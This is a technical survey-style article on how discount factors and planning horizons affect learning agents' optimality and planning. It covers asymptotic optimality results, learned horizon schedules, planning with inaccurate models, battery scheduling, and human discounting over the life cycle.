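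The construction shows that such an agent is possible, but it would be useless in practice. With γ = 0.95, bursts long enough to cover 99% of the weight (90 steps) begin only at an age of about 10³⁹ steps. With two actions, the chance that such a burst contains a particular 90-step sequence of actions is less than one in 10²⁷.

No program can carry out the construction exactly, either, and Lattimore and Hutter show that the same is true of every weakly optimal policy. For any program that chooses the agent's actions, one can write an environment that runs the same program and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent takes a different action from the one the program chooses. They add that such environments are about as complex as the agent and seem rare in a world that isn't hostile.

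Legg and Hutter leave time preference to the environment. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the impossibility results still hold under this approach, but the positive result no longer does.

### How fast the horizon may grow

Lattimore and Hutter left open exactly which weights allow a weakly optimal agent. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, report the answer from Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis. Such an agent exists if and only if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric weights meet this condition, but power weights don't.

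Lattimore proved the second half with an agent called BayesExp, which also handles environments that involve chance. At each step, the agent calculates how much it could expect to learn within its horizon if it only explored. If this is more than a threshold ε, it explores for one full horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step towards the highest expected reward.

A rough count shows that the limit on exploration time rises with the horizon. The agent has limited information to gain, and each round of exploration should yield more than ε. The number of rounds is therefore at most proportional to 1/ε, and the total exploration time is at most proportional to the horizon divided by ε. This time must become negligible compared with the agent's age, even as ε slowly falls to zero. Leike notes that suitable values of ε always exist if the horizon grows more slowly than age, whatever share of the weight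 is used to define the horizon.

The same weights can satisfy both the condition in Hutter's theorem about ergodic environments and Lattimore's condition. With weights of e^(−√k)/√k, for example, the horizon grows roughly as the square root of the agent's age, which Lattimore's condition allows. At age 10,000, half of the remaining weight lies within 140 steps. The ratio of neighbouring weights approaches 1, as Hutter's theorem requires. A Bayes-optimal agent with these weights is therefore self-optimising in ergodic Markov decision processes, and BayesExp with the same weights is weakly optimal in all computable environments.

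A different standard needs no condition on the horizon. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as though it were the true one. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value approaches zero, however fast the horizon grows. This standard allows serious mistakes as long as their probability approaches zero, whereas weak optimality allows them as long as the fraction of time they take up approaches zero.

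In the up-and-down environment, an agent can meet the new standard without being weakly optimal. Suppose an agent with quadratic weights runs one long trial with probability 1/n when its age is about 2ⁿ, starting with n = 2. The chance of a costly trial falls to zero, so the expected loss does too, and the agent meets the new standard. But the probabilities 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … have an infinite sum, so the agent is certain to run infinitely many trials. Each one pushes its average gap above 1/64 again, so it isn't weakly optimal. If a reward can be unlocked from the start, the chance that the agent still hasn't found it after about two million steps is only 1/20.

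### Bounded horizons and strong optimality

Randomness can also help an agent to meet the strong standard. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy meets it under any computable discount, because the agent would eventually have to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues point out that this result doesn't cover randomised policies. A randomised agent can let its chance of exploring fall towards zero and still explore infinitely often, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t.

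The agent Inq chooses among expeditions, or sequences of exploratory actions, of every length. For each length, it finds the sequence that it expects to teach it the most. The probability that it takes the next action of an expedition depends on how much it expects to learn, and is lower for longer expeditions. Inq decides again at every step whether to continue, so its expected future reward stays close to the best possible even while it explores. If an agent instead committed to completing long expeditions, its expected reward would drop sharply each time it began one.

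"A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments" proves that the reinforcement learning agent Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, if its effective horizon is bounded. The proof shows that Inq's predictions become accurate over any fixed number of steps. If the horizon kept growing, Inq would need accurate predictions over ever longer periods, and the horizon might grow faster than Inq could learn to predict that far ahead.

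They "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can meet the strong standard in all computable environments, but they don't prove it. Inq's way of exploring seems unsuited to trials that get longer as the agent ages, though another method might do better. If Inq had a 10% chance of continuing at each step, it would complete a 1,000-step trial with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Cohen and colleagues also compared approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in small grid worlds, where each agent had to find a cell that dispensed rewards. All three used γ = 0.99 but searched only six steps ahead, which covers about 6% of the total discount weight. They performed similarly on a 10 × 10 grid, but Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling on a 20 × 20 grid. Cohen and colleagues say this is probably because the Thompson agent often drew an environment whose dispenser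 was more than six steps away. Its search then found no reward, so it moved at random, while the other two always had a reason to visit new cells. A short lookahead can therefore weaken exploration even if the agent's discounting gives weight to rewards much further ahead.

### Traps and the choice of standard

All of these guarantees compare an agent with the best it could do from its current situation, so they are easy to satisfy after a disaster. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that destroys itself at the first step and gets no reward afterwards, whatever it does. No policy could do better from then on, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as strongly asymptotically optimal.

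Lattimore and Hutter consider this weakness unavoidable when mistakes can be permanent. An agent that doesn't know which of two doors hides a trap can't be sure of avoiding it, and once it is trapped, nothing it learns will get it out. Ergodic environments don't have this problem, because the agent can always recover, and the best policy from its current situation eventually does as well as the best policy from the start.

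The following table compares the results by the environments they cover and the standard they use.

| Environments | Horizon | What must approach zero | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergodic Markov decision processes | grows without limit, with neighbouring weights nearly equal | the gap, after every history | Bayes-optimal agent succeeds |
| Computable, deterministic | fixed (geometric) | the average gap | agent with random bursts succeeds |
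| Computable, deterministic | equal to age (quadratic) | the average gap | no deterministic policy succeeds |
| Computable, with chance | grows more slowly than age | the average gap | BayesExp succeeds |
| Computable, with chance | any | the expected gap | Thompson sampling succeeds |
| Computable, with chance | bounded | the gap itself | Inq succeeds |

Whether a longer horizon helps an agent learn depends on what the agent might have to learn. If every useful trial has a fixed length, a growing horizon makes the agent explore enough on its own. But if trials can become as long as the agent's life so far, a horizon proportional to its age makes it care about questions that would take too long to answer.

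The guarantees also concern behaviour over infinite time and don't bound how long the agent needs. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour.

### A learning agent that lengthens its horizon

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) analyses an agent for which such times can be calculated. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state and adjusts one entry after every step. Its states are summaries of its history, so it doesn't need to know the true state of its environment. Different histories can lead to the same summary.

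The agent aims for a high average reward, but it learns with a discount factor that rises over time. It also adds a bonus to the estimates of actions it has rarely tried, so that it keeps exploring. At step t, its quasi-horizon 1/(1 − γ) is approximately

t^(1/5)

In the analysed version, the horizon changes only at steps 20, 40, 80 and so on, and the agent effectively discards its earlier experience each time.

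The fifth root comes from a compromise between two kinds of loss. Let h be a fixed horizon and T the number of steps the agent will run. Their bound for this simpler case contains a learning loss proportional to h^(3/2) · T^(1/2), because estimates over a longer horizon need more data. It also contains a loss from short-sightedness proportional to T/h. The two are equally large when h = T^(1/5), and the total loss is then proportional to T^(4/5). (The next section takes up the more general case for a shorter horizon when data are few.)

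For the agent with the growing horizon, they measure regret as the total reward lost over T steps compared with the long-run average of some reference policy. With S summary states and A actions, the regret is at most

(120·√(S·A·log(2T²)) + 5τ)·T^(4/5) + 3D·T + (54·S·A + 18·log T)·T^(1/5) + 2τ⁵

Here τ is the reference policy's averaging time, the number of steps its average reward takes to settle. D measures how much the agent loses by giving the same summary to histories with different prospects, over all horizons of at least τ.

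When the bound is divided by T, every term except 3D shrinks to zero as T grows. So if the summaries are good enough that D = 0, the agent does as well as the reference policy in the long run. Competing with a policy whose averaging time is τ takes time proportional to τ⁵. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states in the environment, so it applies even to environments far too complex for the agent to represent.

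The constants are very large, however. With two summary states and two actions, the bound on regret per step falls below 1 only after about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret per step can't exceed 1 anyway, and the bound is uninformative before then. Dong and colleagues say that bounds of this kind are usually weak and give little precise guidance for design.

They also simulated a service station with those two states and two actions. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service always takes one step and costs $0.50, while slow service is free but has a 50% chance of finishing at each step. The chance that a new customer arrives depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. In the long run, always serving fast earns $0.50 per step, and always serving slowly earns about $0.09.

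Occasional fast service achieves almost nothing here, because one slow service among the last twelve keeps customers away. Two simpler agents never moved away from slow service. One assumed the arrival rate was fixed, and the other tested only small increases in the share of fast service. The Q-learning agent eventually did better, although its state recorded only whether a customer was present. This environment also rewards a sustained trial, but the trial always covers twelve customers, no matter how long the agent has been running.

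The agent in this simulation used a smaller bonus and smoother changes than the schedule in the proof, and no resets. It took far longer to improve when it used the proof's schedule. Both versions lengthened the horizon in proportion to t^(1/5), so the difference must have come from the other settings.

Even so, Dong and colleagues suggest that the horizon's growth rate may be "onerously slow". Their agent needs about 100,000 steps to reach a horizon of 10 steps and about 10 billion to reach a horizon of 100, which would take about 32 years at ten steps a second. They suspect that a better agent could need fewer steps, but they conjecture that in some environments any agent needs at least about h³ steps of experience to plan effectively over h steps. For a horizon of 100, that would be a million steps, or about 28 hours at the same rate.

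## Why an imperfect model can favour a shorter horizon

An agent needs more data to estimate rewards over a long horizon than over a short one, which is why Dong and colleagues' agent starts with a short horizon and lengthens it. Agents that plan with a learned model face the same trade-off. If the model was learned from little data, an agent can get better long-term results by planning mainly for near-term rewards.

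This sounds contradictory because a single γ has so far served two purposes. The evaluation discount, γₑ, determines how much later rewards count when someone judges the agent's results. The planning discount, γ, is what the agent uses to compute its plan. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separated the two and explained why the best γ can be well below γₑ. They credit Petrik and Scherrer with showing earlier that a shorter horizon can help when a model is wrong because it is too simple. Their own explanation applies to models that are wrong because the agent has too little data, and much of the later research starts from it.

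### Mistaking chance for a long-term advantage

Suppose an agent must choose once between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 0.1 and action B gives nothing. Either action then leads to a good place, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or to a bad place, which gives nothing. Both actions lead to the good place half of the time, so A is better, but the agent doesn't know this. It has tried each action five times and treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities.

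If B led to the good place three times and A twice, the agent concludes that B raises the chance of getting there by 0.2. With γ = 0.99, the good place is worth 99, so this imaginary advantage is worth 19.8 and outweighs the 0.1 that A really offers. With γ = 0.2, the good place is worth 0.25 and the imaginary advantage 0.05, so the agent correctly picks A. An agent with γ above 1/3 picks B whenever B did better in the trials, which happens with probability 38%, while an agent with γ below 1/11 never picks B.

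A short horizon does worse when the actions' later effects really differ. Suppose B leads to the good place 60% of the time and A only 40%. B is then better by 19.7 when judged with γₑ = 0.99. The agent with γ = 0.99 still fails to choose B in 37% of cases, because five trials are so few, but an agent with γ below 1/11 fails every time. Shortening the horizon therefore helps only if the later effects of the actions are similar enough, or the data poor enough, that the agent's estimates of those effects are mostly noise.

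### The two parts of the bound

Jiang and colleagues consider an agent that observes n outcomes of every action in every state, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and plans as though the estimates were exact. Its planning loss is the value it gives up compared with the best policy, judged in the true environment with γₑ and in the state where the gap is largest. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the planning loss is at most

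1/(1 − γₑ) − 1/(1 − γ) + 2/(1 − γ)² · √(ln(2·S·A·N/δ)/(2n))

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and N the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning discount γ.

Together, the first two terms bound the loss from ignoring the far future. They are the difference between the quasi-horizons of γₑ and γ, which shrinks to zero as γ rises to γₑ.

The last term bounds the loss from errors in the model, and it grows with γ. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is there because values can be that large, and the other because errors accumulate over about that many steps. The agent picks whichever policy looks best in its model, so a larger N makes it more likely that some policy looks good by luck, which statisticians call overfitting.

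Jiang and colleagues count the candidates by keeping the rewards fixed and asking which policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. Suppose the diner from the pizza example knows all four rewards but not how a dish changes tomorrow's state. Below γ = 0.2, the only policy that can be optimal is choosing pizza in both states. From 0.2 upward, choosing pasta after pizza can be optimal too. Choosing pasta after pasta is never optimal, because later rewards could not make up for receiving 0.1 instead of 1.0.

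In general, N is 1 at γ = 0 (if no state has two actions tied for the best reward) and never falls as γ rises. The proof that N never falls relies on slowing the environment down. For example, a policy that is optimal at γ = 0.5 is also optimal at γ = 0.9 in a version of the same environment where the agent stays put with probability 8/9 at each step. With 10 states and 2 actions, N reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is high enough, provided that the best available reward isn't the same in every state.

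The bound correctly shows the direction of the effect but is far too loose for choosing γ. The next table applies it to an environment with 10 states, 2 actions, γₑ = 0.99 and δ = 5%, counting all 1,024 policies. The loss in this environment cannot exceed 100.

| Observations of each action in each state | γ at which the bound is lowest | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 98.5 |
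| 10,000 | 0.90 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 0.97 | 85 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 52 |

Jiang and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't assume the rewards are known. It replaces N with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random noise. They didn't prove that this complexity rises with γ, but on average it did in 10,000 random environments.

### Experiments with random environments

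For their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 environments of the size used in the table, in which each action can lead to five of the ten states. The agent learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of ten random actions each. With 50 runs, it had seen each action in each state about 25 times on average. For every environment and sample size, the researchers drew 1,000 datasets and tested planning discounts from 0 to 0.99.

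The best planning discount rose with the amount of data, and this trend also held within almost every individual environment. Its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, even though γₑ was 0.99 throughout. At these sample sizes the bound is lowest at γ = 0, so choosing γ to minimise the bound would have made the agent far too short-sighted.

A related test showed the typical pattern of overfitting. When Jiang and colleagues evaluated the plans in the estimated model, a higher γ always gave a better result. In the true environment, results first improved, then got worse as γ approached 0.99.

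Limiting the lookahead depth has a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues tested the search method UCT on *RockSample*, a benchmark in which a rover has to find out which rocks are worth collecting. UCT had a correct simulator, so the errors came from the limited number of simulated runs per decision. An intermediate depth earned the most reward with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 runs, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. The researchers tried depths only up to about 20, although episodes usually last hundreds of steps.

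These results may overstate how often short planning helps. If every action moves the agent at random to one of half the states, its position a few steps later depends little on what it does now, as in the first version of the example with actions A and B. If the agent must instead fetch a key long before it reaches the door, a γ of 0.5 could make it ignore the key.

### A lower discount as a penalty

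Planning with a discount factor γ lower than γₑ has the same effect as keeping γₑ and adding to the model a probability of 1 − γ/γₑ that the process ends after each step. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, this probability is about 9%. The agent plans as though the process might end soon, which limits how much it can lose by relying on its model's predictions about later steps.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related result for temporal-difference learning, in which an agent estimates values directly from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the old state towards the reward plus γ times its estimate V for the new state. This target can also be written as

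reward + γₑ·V − (γₑ − γ)·V

The lower discount factor therefore adds a term that pulls estimates down in proportion to the value expected next. Amit and colleagues showed that, for several methods of this kind, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty to the quantity the method minimises. Penalties against overfitting are standard in machine learning, where they are called regularisation.

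They then compared a lower γ with the most common penalty, L2, which is proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. How well the lower γ worked depended strongly on the amount of data, its distribution over the states, and how quickly the starting state stops affecting which states the agent visits.

The distribution matters because an L2 penalty mainly corrects estimates that rest on little data. Suppose an agent has seen one state 100 times and another twice, and it keeps a separate estimate for each. An L2 penalty of strength 2 multiplies the first estimate by 100/102 and the second by 2/4. Lowering γ reduces the weight of later rewards by the same factor in both states, so it may correct the rare state too little and the common state unnecessarily. However, it does not change the weight of the immediate reward, whereas L2 shrinks the whole estimate.

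### When the agent can't see the whole state

In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) criticise Jiang and colleagues' bound for ignoring the structure of the environment. Their own bound accounts for how much the agent's actions affect the next state and how much the states differ in value. If actions don't affect the next state, as when a website's recommendations don't influence what its visitors want later, a planning discount of 0 loses nothing. Their bound is tighter than the earlier one when the model's errors cause little loss or γ is close to 1, but not in every case.

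They also studied agents that see only part of the state. They generated 10,000 environments with 10 states each and merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 groups, so that the agent could see only which group it was in. They then computed the Blackwell discount factor, above which a longer horizon brings no improvement. It tended to fall as the number of groups fell, and it was 0 with a single group.

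This doesn't show that an agent that can't tell some states apart should ignore the future. Lefebvre and Durand computed these factors in the merged model, which assumes that every state in a group is equally likely. In such a model, a diner who can't remember last night's dish would expect 0.8 a night from pizza and 0.3 from pasta, with no effect on later evenings. The myopic choice, pizza every night, is optimal in the model but actually earns 0.6. Choosing pizza at random 81% of the time would earn 0.63. A diner who keeps a note of each meal could alternate and earn 0.75, a larger gain than any choice of γ would bring.

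A second experiment used CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Lefebvre and Durand used the PPO algorithm to train ten agents for each combination of five discount factors between 0 and 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the longest horizon did best. With moderate noise, shorter horizons could do better, and with strong noise no agent learned the task.

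### Events outside the agent's control

Some parts of a model are harder to learn than others. A hospital may know exactly how many beds it has but not how many patients an epidemic will bring. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, study agents that understand their own actions perfectly but have a poor model of such outside inputs. The part of their bound that comes from model errors is

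γ/(1 − γ) × error in the input model × largest difference an input can make to value

It is zero for an agent that looks only one step ahead, because such an agent never uses its predictions of later inputs.

They tested this on states arranged in a ring, with an input that switched at random between two values. The input could have no influence, reverse the effect of the agent's two actions, or do something in between. They drew 10,000 badly wrong input models for each strength of influence. As the input's influence or the model's error grew, the planning discount that gave the smallest loss fell.

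Experiments in a version of CartPole showed that one agent may need different horizons in different situations. The reward per step was 0.5 when the cart was in a safe zone in the middle, 1.25 in a high-reward zone to one side, and −0.25 elsewhere. With two of the four inputs, the high-reward zone never moved. With the other two, it had a 90% chance of switching sides at each step, but the agents' model assumed that it stayed still. Lefebvre and Durand trained ten agents for each of five discount factors from 0.92 to 0.99 on 100,000 recorded steps.

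When the reward zone stayed still, agents with a longer horizon earned more because they accepted losing some reward to get there. When the zone kept moving, planning far ahead sometimes led to very poor results. A cart that waits on one side while the zone moves earns 1.25 half of the time and −0.25 the other half. This averages 0.5, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the safe zone.

Lefebvre and Durand prove that inputs with similar long-term effects should have similar best discounts, but to do so they assume that the planning loss is a strongly convex function of γ, roughly a single bowl-shaped curve. They also assume that the rest of the model is correct, which is rarely true in practice. They mention an alternative by Rathnam and colleagues, who keep the same horizon everywhere and correct the model's predictions more strongly where those predictions are less certain.

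### Battery scheduling with imperfect forecasts

de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, study a case where the errors grow with distance. Their simulated battery buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. A program plans over a moving window, carries out the first few hours of the plan, and replans when a new forecast arrives.

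They distinguish two window lengths. The first, which they call the effective planning horizon, is the shortest window that earns practically the maximum profit when the program knows all future prices. (It is unrelated to the half-weight measure of the same name.) The second is the window that earns the most with real forecasts. They call the difference between the two the "uncertainty gap".

The first length depends on the type of storage. A lithium battery can charge and discharge quickly, so prices far ahead hardly affect what it should do now. Flow batteries and hydrogen storage take several hours per cycle, so they need a longer window, which exposes them more to forecast errors.

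The researchers generated artificial prices from regular cycles and random fluctuations so that they could vary one factor at a time. They then added forecast errors that persisted from hour to hour and were larger for hours further ahead. Larger errors consistently shortened the best window for all types of battery, and real market data showed the same general trend.

Trading costs make acting on a wrong forecast expensive. In one battery-trading setup, the battery pays 1.2 times the market price plus €0.07 and receives the market price minus €0.01. If it buys when the market price is €0.10, the price must double to €0.20 before the battery can sell without a loss, even if no energy is lost in charging.

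The best window with forecasts can be longer than the window that is sufficient with perfect information, although the researchers state that it can't. Suppose the price is 1 today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after, and that buying and selling a unit costs 0.5 in total. With perfect information, a two-day window is sufficient. But if the forecast is wrongly 1.2 for tomorrow and 1.9 for the day after, a program with a two-day window doesn't buy, because a gain of 0.2 wouldn't cover the cost. With a three-day window, it buys today, planning to sell at 1.9, and then sells at 2 tomorrow when it receives the true price. A longer window can therefore make up for an error about *when* prices will rise, although this seems to matter less than the general growth of forecast errors further ahead.

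### Setting the horizon from experience

None of these studies gives a value of γ that suits every amount of data, so the agent or its designer has to find one for the data available. The most direct way is to test several candidates on data that the agent didn't use for planning. Jiang and colleagues divided the observations into three parts, built a model from two of them, planned in that model with each candidate γ, and scored the plans with γₑ in a model built from the third. They did this three times, using a different part for the test each time.

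In 10,000 random environments, this method performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every sample size. No single fixed γ did so, since 0.3 did badly with plenty of data and 0.99 did badly with little. But a small test sample biases the score because it misses some of the outcomes possible in the real environment. The model built from it therefore looks too predictable, which can favour a short-sighted policy.

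An agent can also adjust γ continuously while it learns. It updates its policy with the current γ, measures the results on new experience, and calculates whether a slightly higher or lower γ would have improved them. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) credits Xu and colleagues (2018), among others, with large improvements from learning the discount factor, but adds that existing research doesn't formally explain these improvements. The agent must judge every γ by the same evaluation discount. Otherwise it may raise γ just to make the discounted total larger, since a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If it measures results only over the next few steps, it will tend to choose a γ that is too low.

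*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus et al., 2019) describes a third approach, which is to learn values for several discount factors at once from the same experience. An agent with separate estimates for γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 can switch between horizons without relearning its values. But it still needs a test on new data to decide which horizon to trust, and its estimates for the longest horizon remain the least reliable.

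The agent can also simply lengthen its horizon as data accumulate. Lefebvre and Durand cite François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015) as evidence that even a naive method of choosing the discount automatically can make a large difference. Khetarpal and colleagues study this for an agent that faces a series of related tasks and has only m observations of each action in each state per task. It combines the new observations with the average of its earlier models. At task t, the earlier models have a weight of

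1/(σ²·(1 + 1/t)·m + 1)

where σ is the largest difference between a transition probability in one task and its average over all tasks. With σ = 0.01 and m = 5, the earlier models have more than 99.9% of the weight.

In an experiment with 15 closely related tasks and γₑ = 0.99, the best planning discount was below 0.5 at first and above 0.7 later. When the tasks had less in common (σ = 0.047), the best discount stayed at about 0.5 and the earlier tasks helped little.

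Khetarpal and colleagues tried two schedules for raising γ. One adapts Dong and colleagues' fifth-root rule, but counts relevant observations instead of the agent's age. The other sets γ to

(1 − C)/(1 + C)

plus an offset of 0.25 to 0.5, up to a maximum of 1. For closely related tasks, C is approximately (σ + 1/√m)/√t. In their experiment, C falls from 0.46 at the first task to 0.12 at the fifteenth, so the formula gives 0.37 and then 0.79 before the offset, which fits the best discounts they measured. As printed, their rule replaces the formula with 1 whenever C is below 1/2, which would already apply at the first task. This seems to be a slip, because the function they minimise is lowest at (1 − C)/(1 + C) for every C between 0 and 1.

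Both schedules did much better than planning with γₑ from the start, and about as well as the best fixed γ chosen in hindsight. But they depend on a good estimate of σ. If the agent overestimates how similar the tasks are, it relies on a wrong model and lengthens its horizon when it shouldn't. The experiments also used a simulator that supplied every observation at the start of each task, whereas most agents have to collect their own.

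Raising γ can also make plans unstable. In the waiting example, where stopping at step k pays k/(k + 1), an agent waits if its current γ is above 1 − 1/(k + 1)². If γ rises fast enough to stay above this threshold, the agent never stops. Capping γ at an evaluation discount below 1 prevents this, because the threshold eventually rises above the cap.

### Accuracy one step ahead

An agent can't choose its horizon just by checking how well its model predicts the next step, because a model with a smaller error at one step can have a larger error at a hundred. Suppose two models predict the position of a moving object. The first makes an independent random error of about 0.1 at each step, and the second predicts 0.05 too far to the right at every step. After one step the second is more accurate, and after four steps both are off by about 0.2. After 100 steps the first is off by about 1, because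 its random errors partly cancel out, while the second is off by 5.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found such a reversal when reproducing LeWorldModel, a method that learns to predict a compressed description of the next video frames. The task was to steer a point through two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared three trained models whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven, including one model released by the method's inventors.

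For goals 25 frames ahead, the more accurate models reached the goal more often. For goals 100 frames ahead, the least accurate of the three models did best by a wide margin, and the other two ended up farther from the goal than an agent moving at random. With the longer time limit, success rates ranged from 14% to 80%. The inventors' model reached 84% of the nearer goals but only 14% of the distant ones.

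The comparison covers three models, one task and one training run per configuration, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. The distant goals also differed in more than distance. No recorded episode was longer than 101 frames, so these goals could come only from episodes in which the agent that collected the data ran out of time. Still, the result shows that a good one-step score doesn't guarantee good long plans. A designer who wants to plan 100 steps ahead should test the model's predictions, or preferably the resulting plans, over 100 steps.

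### Planning short without valuing the future less

All of these results take the evaluation discount as given. When Jiang and colleagues report that γ = 0.6 can beat γ = 0.99, they mean that planning with 0.6 can earn a higher return as measured with 0.99. This advantage disappears as the data improve. If the lower γ reflected a preference for earlier rewards, better data wouldn't change it.

A shorter horizon helps these agents because they treat their estimates as certain. A Bayes-optimal agent, which plans with all the models it considers possible, has no such reason to lower γ. If its beliefs match the range of environments it may face, no policy has a higher expected value under γₑ than its own, including any it could find by planning with a lower γ. But Bayes-optimal planning usually takes far too much computation, so a lower γ can be a substitute that takes less.

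Lowering γ is risky for an agent that collects its own data. In Jiang and colleagues' main experiment, the data came from random actions, so γ did not affect what the agent learned. In the earlier example of a slot machine with one known and one unknown lever, an agent with γ below 0.833 never tries the unknown lever. An agent that lowers its γ because it knows little may therefore stop looking for the information that would let it plan further ahead. It can avoid this by using the lower γ only to choose among familiar options, and γₑ to decide what is worth finding out.

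A lower γ also makes the agent ignore distant events that it can predict well. Suppose an agent normally receives 1 at every step and could gain an extra 0.001 now by signing a contract that ends all its rewards 20 steps from now. With γ = 0.6, those lost rewards are worth only 0.00009, so it signs. With γₑ = 0.99, they are worth about 82. The agent can predict this loss and see that signing is a mistake even if its model of almost everything else that far ahead is poor.

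## Human planning over a remaining life

A horizon proportional to age is appealing partly because people seem to plan in a similar way. Hutter remarked that people of age k plan no more than perhaps k years ahead, which would put the human value of the multiplier β at about 1. Lattimore and Hutter gave a related reason for studying non-geometric discount functions, namely that people "generally become less myopic as they grow older".

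Both remarks are casual observations without data. For discounting in general, Lattimore and Hutter cite a 2002 review by the economists Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue. But *Time Preferences over the Life Cycle and Household Saving Puzzles* (Kureishi, Paule-Paludkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) points out that, according to this review, "no longitudinal studies have been conducted" to test whether people's time preferences are stable.

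Hutter's remark is also too weak to support his rule. It sets only an upper limit on how far ahead people plan, so it fits both a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old who plan five years ahead. For power discounting to resemble human planning, people's horizons would have to grow roughly in proportion to their age.

### Experience grows while remaining life shrinks

Each year, people learn more about their work, their health and the people around them. They can therefore predict further into the future, which is a reason to plan further ahead. But they also have less time left, so there is less future to plan for.

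Suppose that nobody can usefully plan more years ahead than they have already lived, and that everyone dies at 80. The planning horizon at age k is then the smaller of k and 80 − k. It is 20 years at age 20, peaks at 40 years at age 40, and falls to 20 years at age 60. These assumptions are invented, but they show that a horizon could grow during the first half of life and shrink during the second.

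In reality, the risk of dying rises gradually. Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, uses the Gompertz law, under which the yearly risk at age x is

(1/b) · e^((x − m)/b)

Milevsky applies the law to a 65-year-old, using m = 89.3 and b = 9.5. With these values, the risk of death doubles about every 6.6 years. The next table extends the same curve to other ages.

| Age | Yearly risk of dying | Expected remaining years | Chance of living as long again |
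|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.06% | 44 | 69% |
| 50 | 0.17% | 35 | 5% |
| 60 | 0.48% | 25 | practically none |
| 70 | 1.4% | 17 | practically none |
| 80 | 4.0% | 10 | practically none |

On this curve, age and expected remaining life are equal at 42, so the peak hardly moves from the 40 of the illustration.

An agent with an unknown but constant risk of stopping has reason to expect a longer future the longer it survives. People don't, because their risk of dying rises with age, and they know roughly how fast from mortality records. Reaching 70 suggests that someone is healthier than average for their generation, but a typical 70-year-old can still expect fewer further years than a typical 60-year-old.

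### Saving for an uncertain lifetime

Economists have a standard way of including this risk in a plan. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied how people should spend and save when they don't know when they will die. Milevsky writes the basic objective as the expected value of

∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c(t)) dt

from now until death. Here c(t) is the rate of spending t years from now, u is the utility it gives, and ρ is the person's impatience. People can enjoy spending only while they are alive, so the weight of a moment t years ahead is e^(−ρt) times the chance of surviving until then.

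*On Uncertain Lifetimes* uses a version with separate periods and no impatience, so the survival probabilities are the only discount weights. The quasi-horizon is then the expected remaining life, which falls from 44 years at age 40 to 10 years at age 80, according to the table above.

This shrinking horizon doesn't make plans unstable. A 60-year-old's chance of reaching 80 is a 40-year-old's chance of reaching 80 divided by their chance of reaching 60. The divisor is the same for every later age, so all the weights change by the same factor, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires. A consistent planner's horizon can therefore shorten or lengthen with age.

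A person's weights are hard to work out from how they spend. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility has 100 units for two periods, earns no interest, and has a 50% chance of living to the second. The best plan is to spend 66.7 units in the first period and keep 33.3 for the second.

Now suppose the person can buy a fair annuity, a contract that pays only if they survive. Each unit they put into it pays 2 units in the second period, because half of the buyers die. The person still spends 66.7 units in the first period but can now spend 66.7 in the second too. Planned spending stays level with the annuity and falls by half without it, even though the weights are 1 and 1/2 in both cases.

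The usual life-cycle model predicts that young people save more, and retired people use up their savings faster, than they actually do. Kureishi and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to Japanese data and found that letting the discount rate fall with age improved the fit to spending by about 40% and the fit to savings by about 30%.

Older people may also spend slowly for reasons other than a longer horizon. Kureishi and colleagues list earlier explanations, including the wish to leave money to heirs, the risk of large medical bills and mistaken beliefs about survival. They present falling discount rates as an addition to these.

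### Discount rates at different ages

Psychologists and economists measure discounting more directly by asking people to choose between less money soon and more money later. In *Discounting of Delayed Rewards*, Green, Fry and Myerson (1994) gave this choice to children, young adults and older adults, using imaginary rewards. Children discounted delayed money most steeply and older adults least. The study had only 36 participants and used a delayed reward of $1,000, according to Coglode's *Delay Discounting*, a popular summary.

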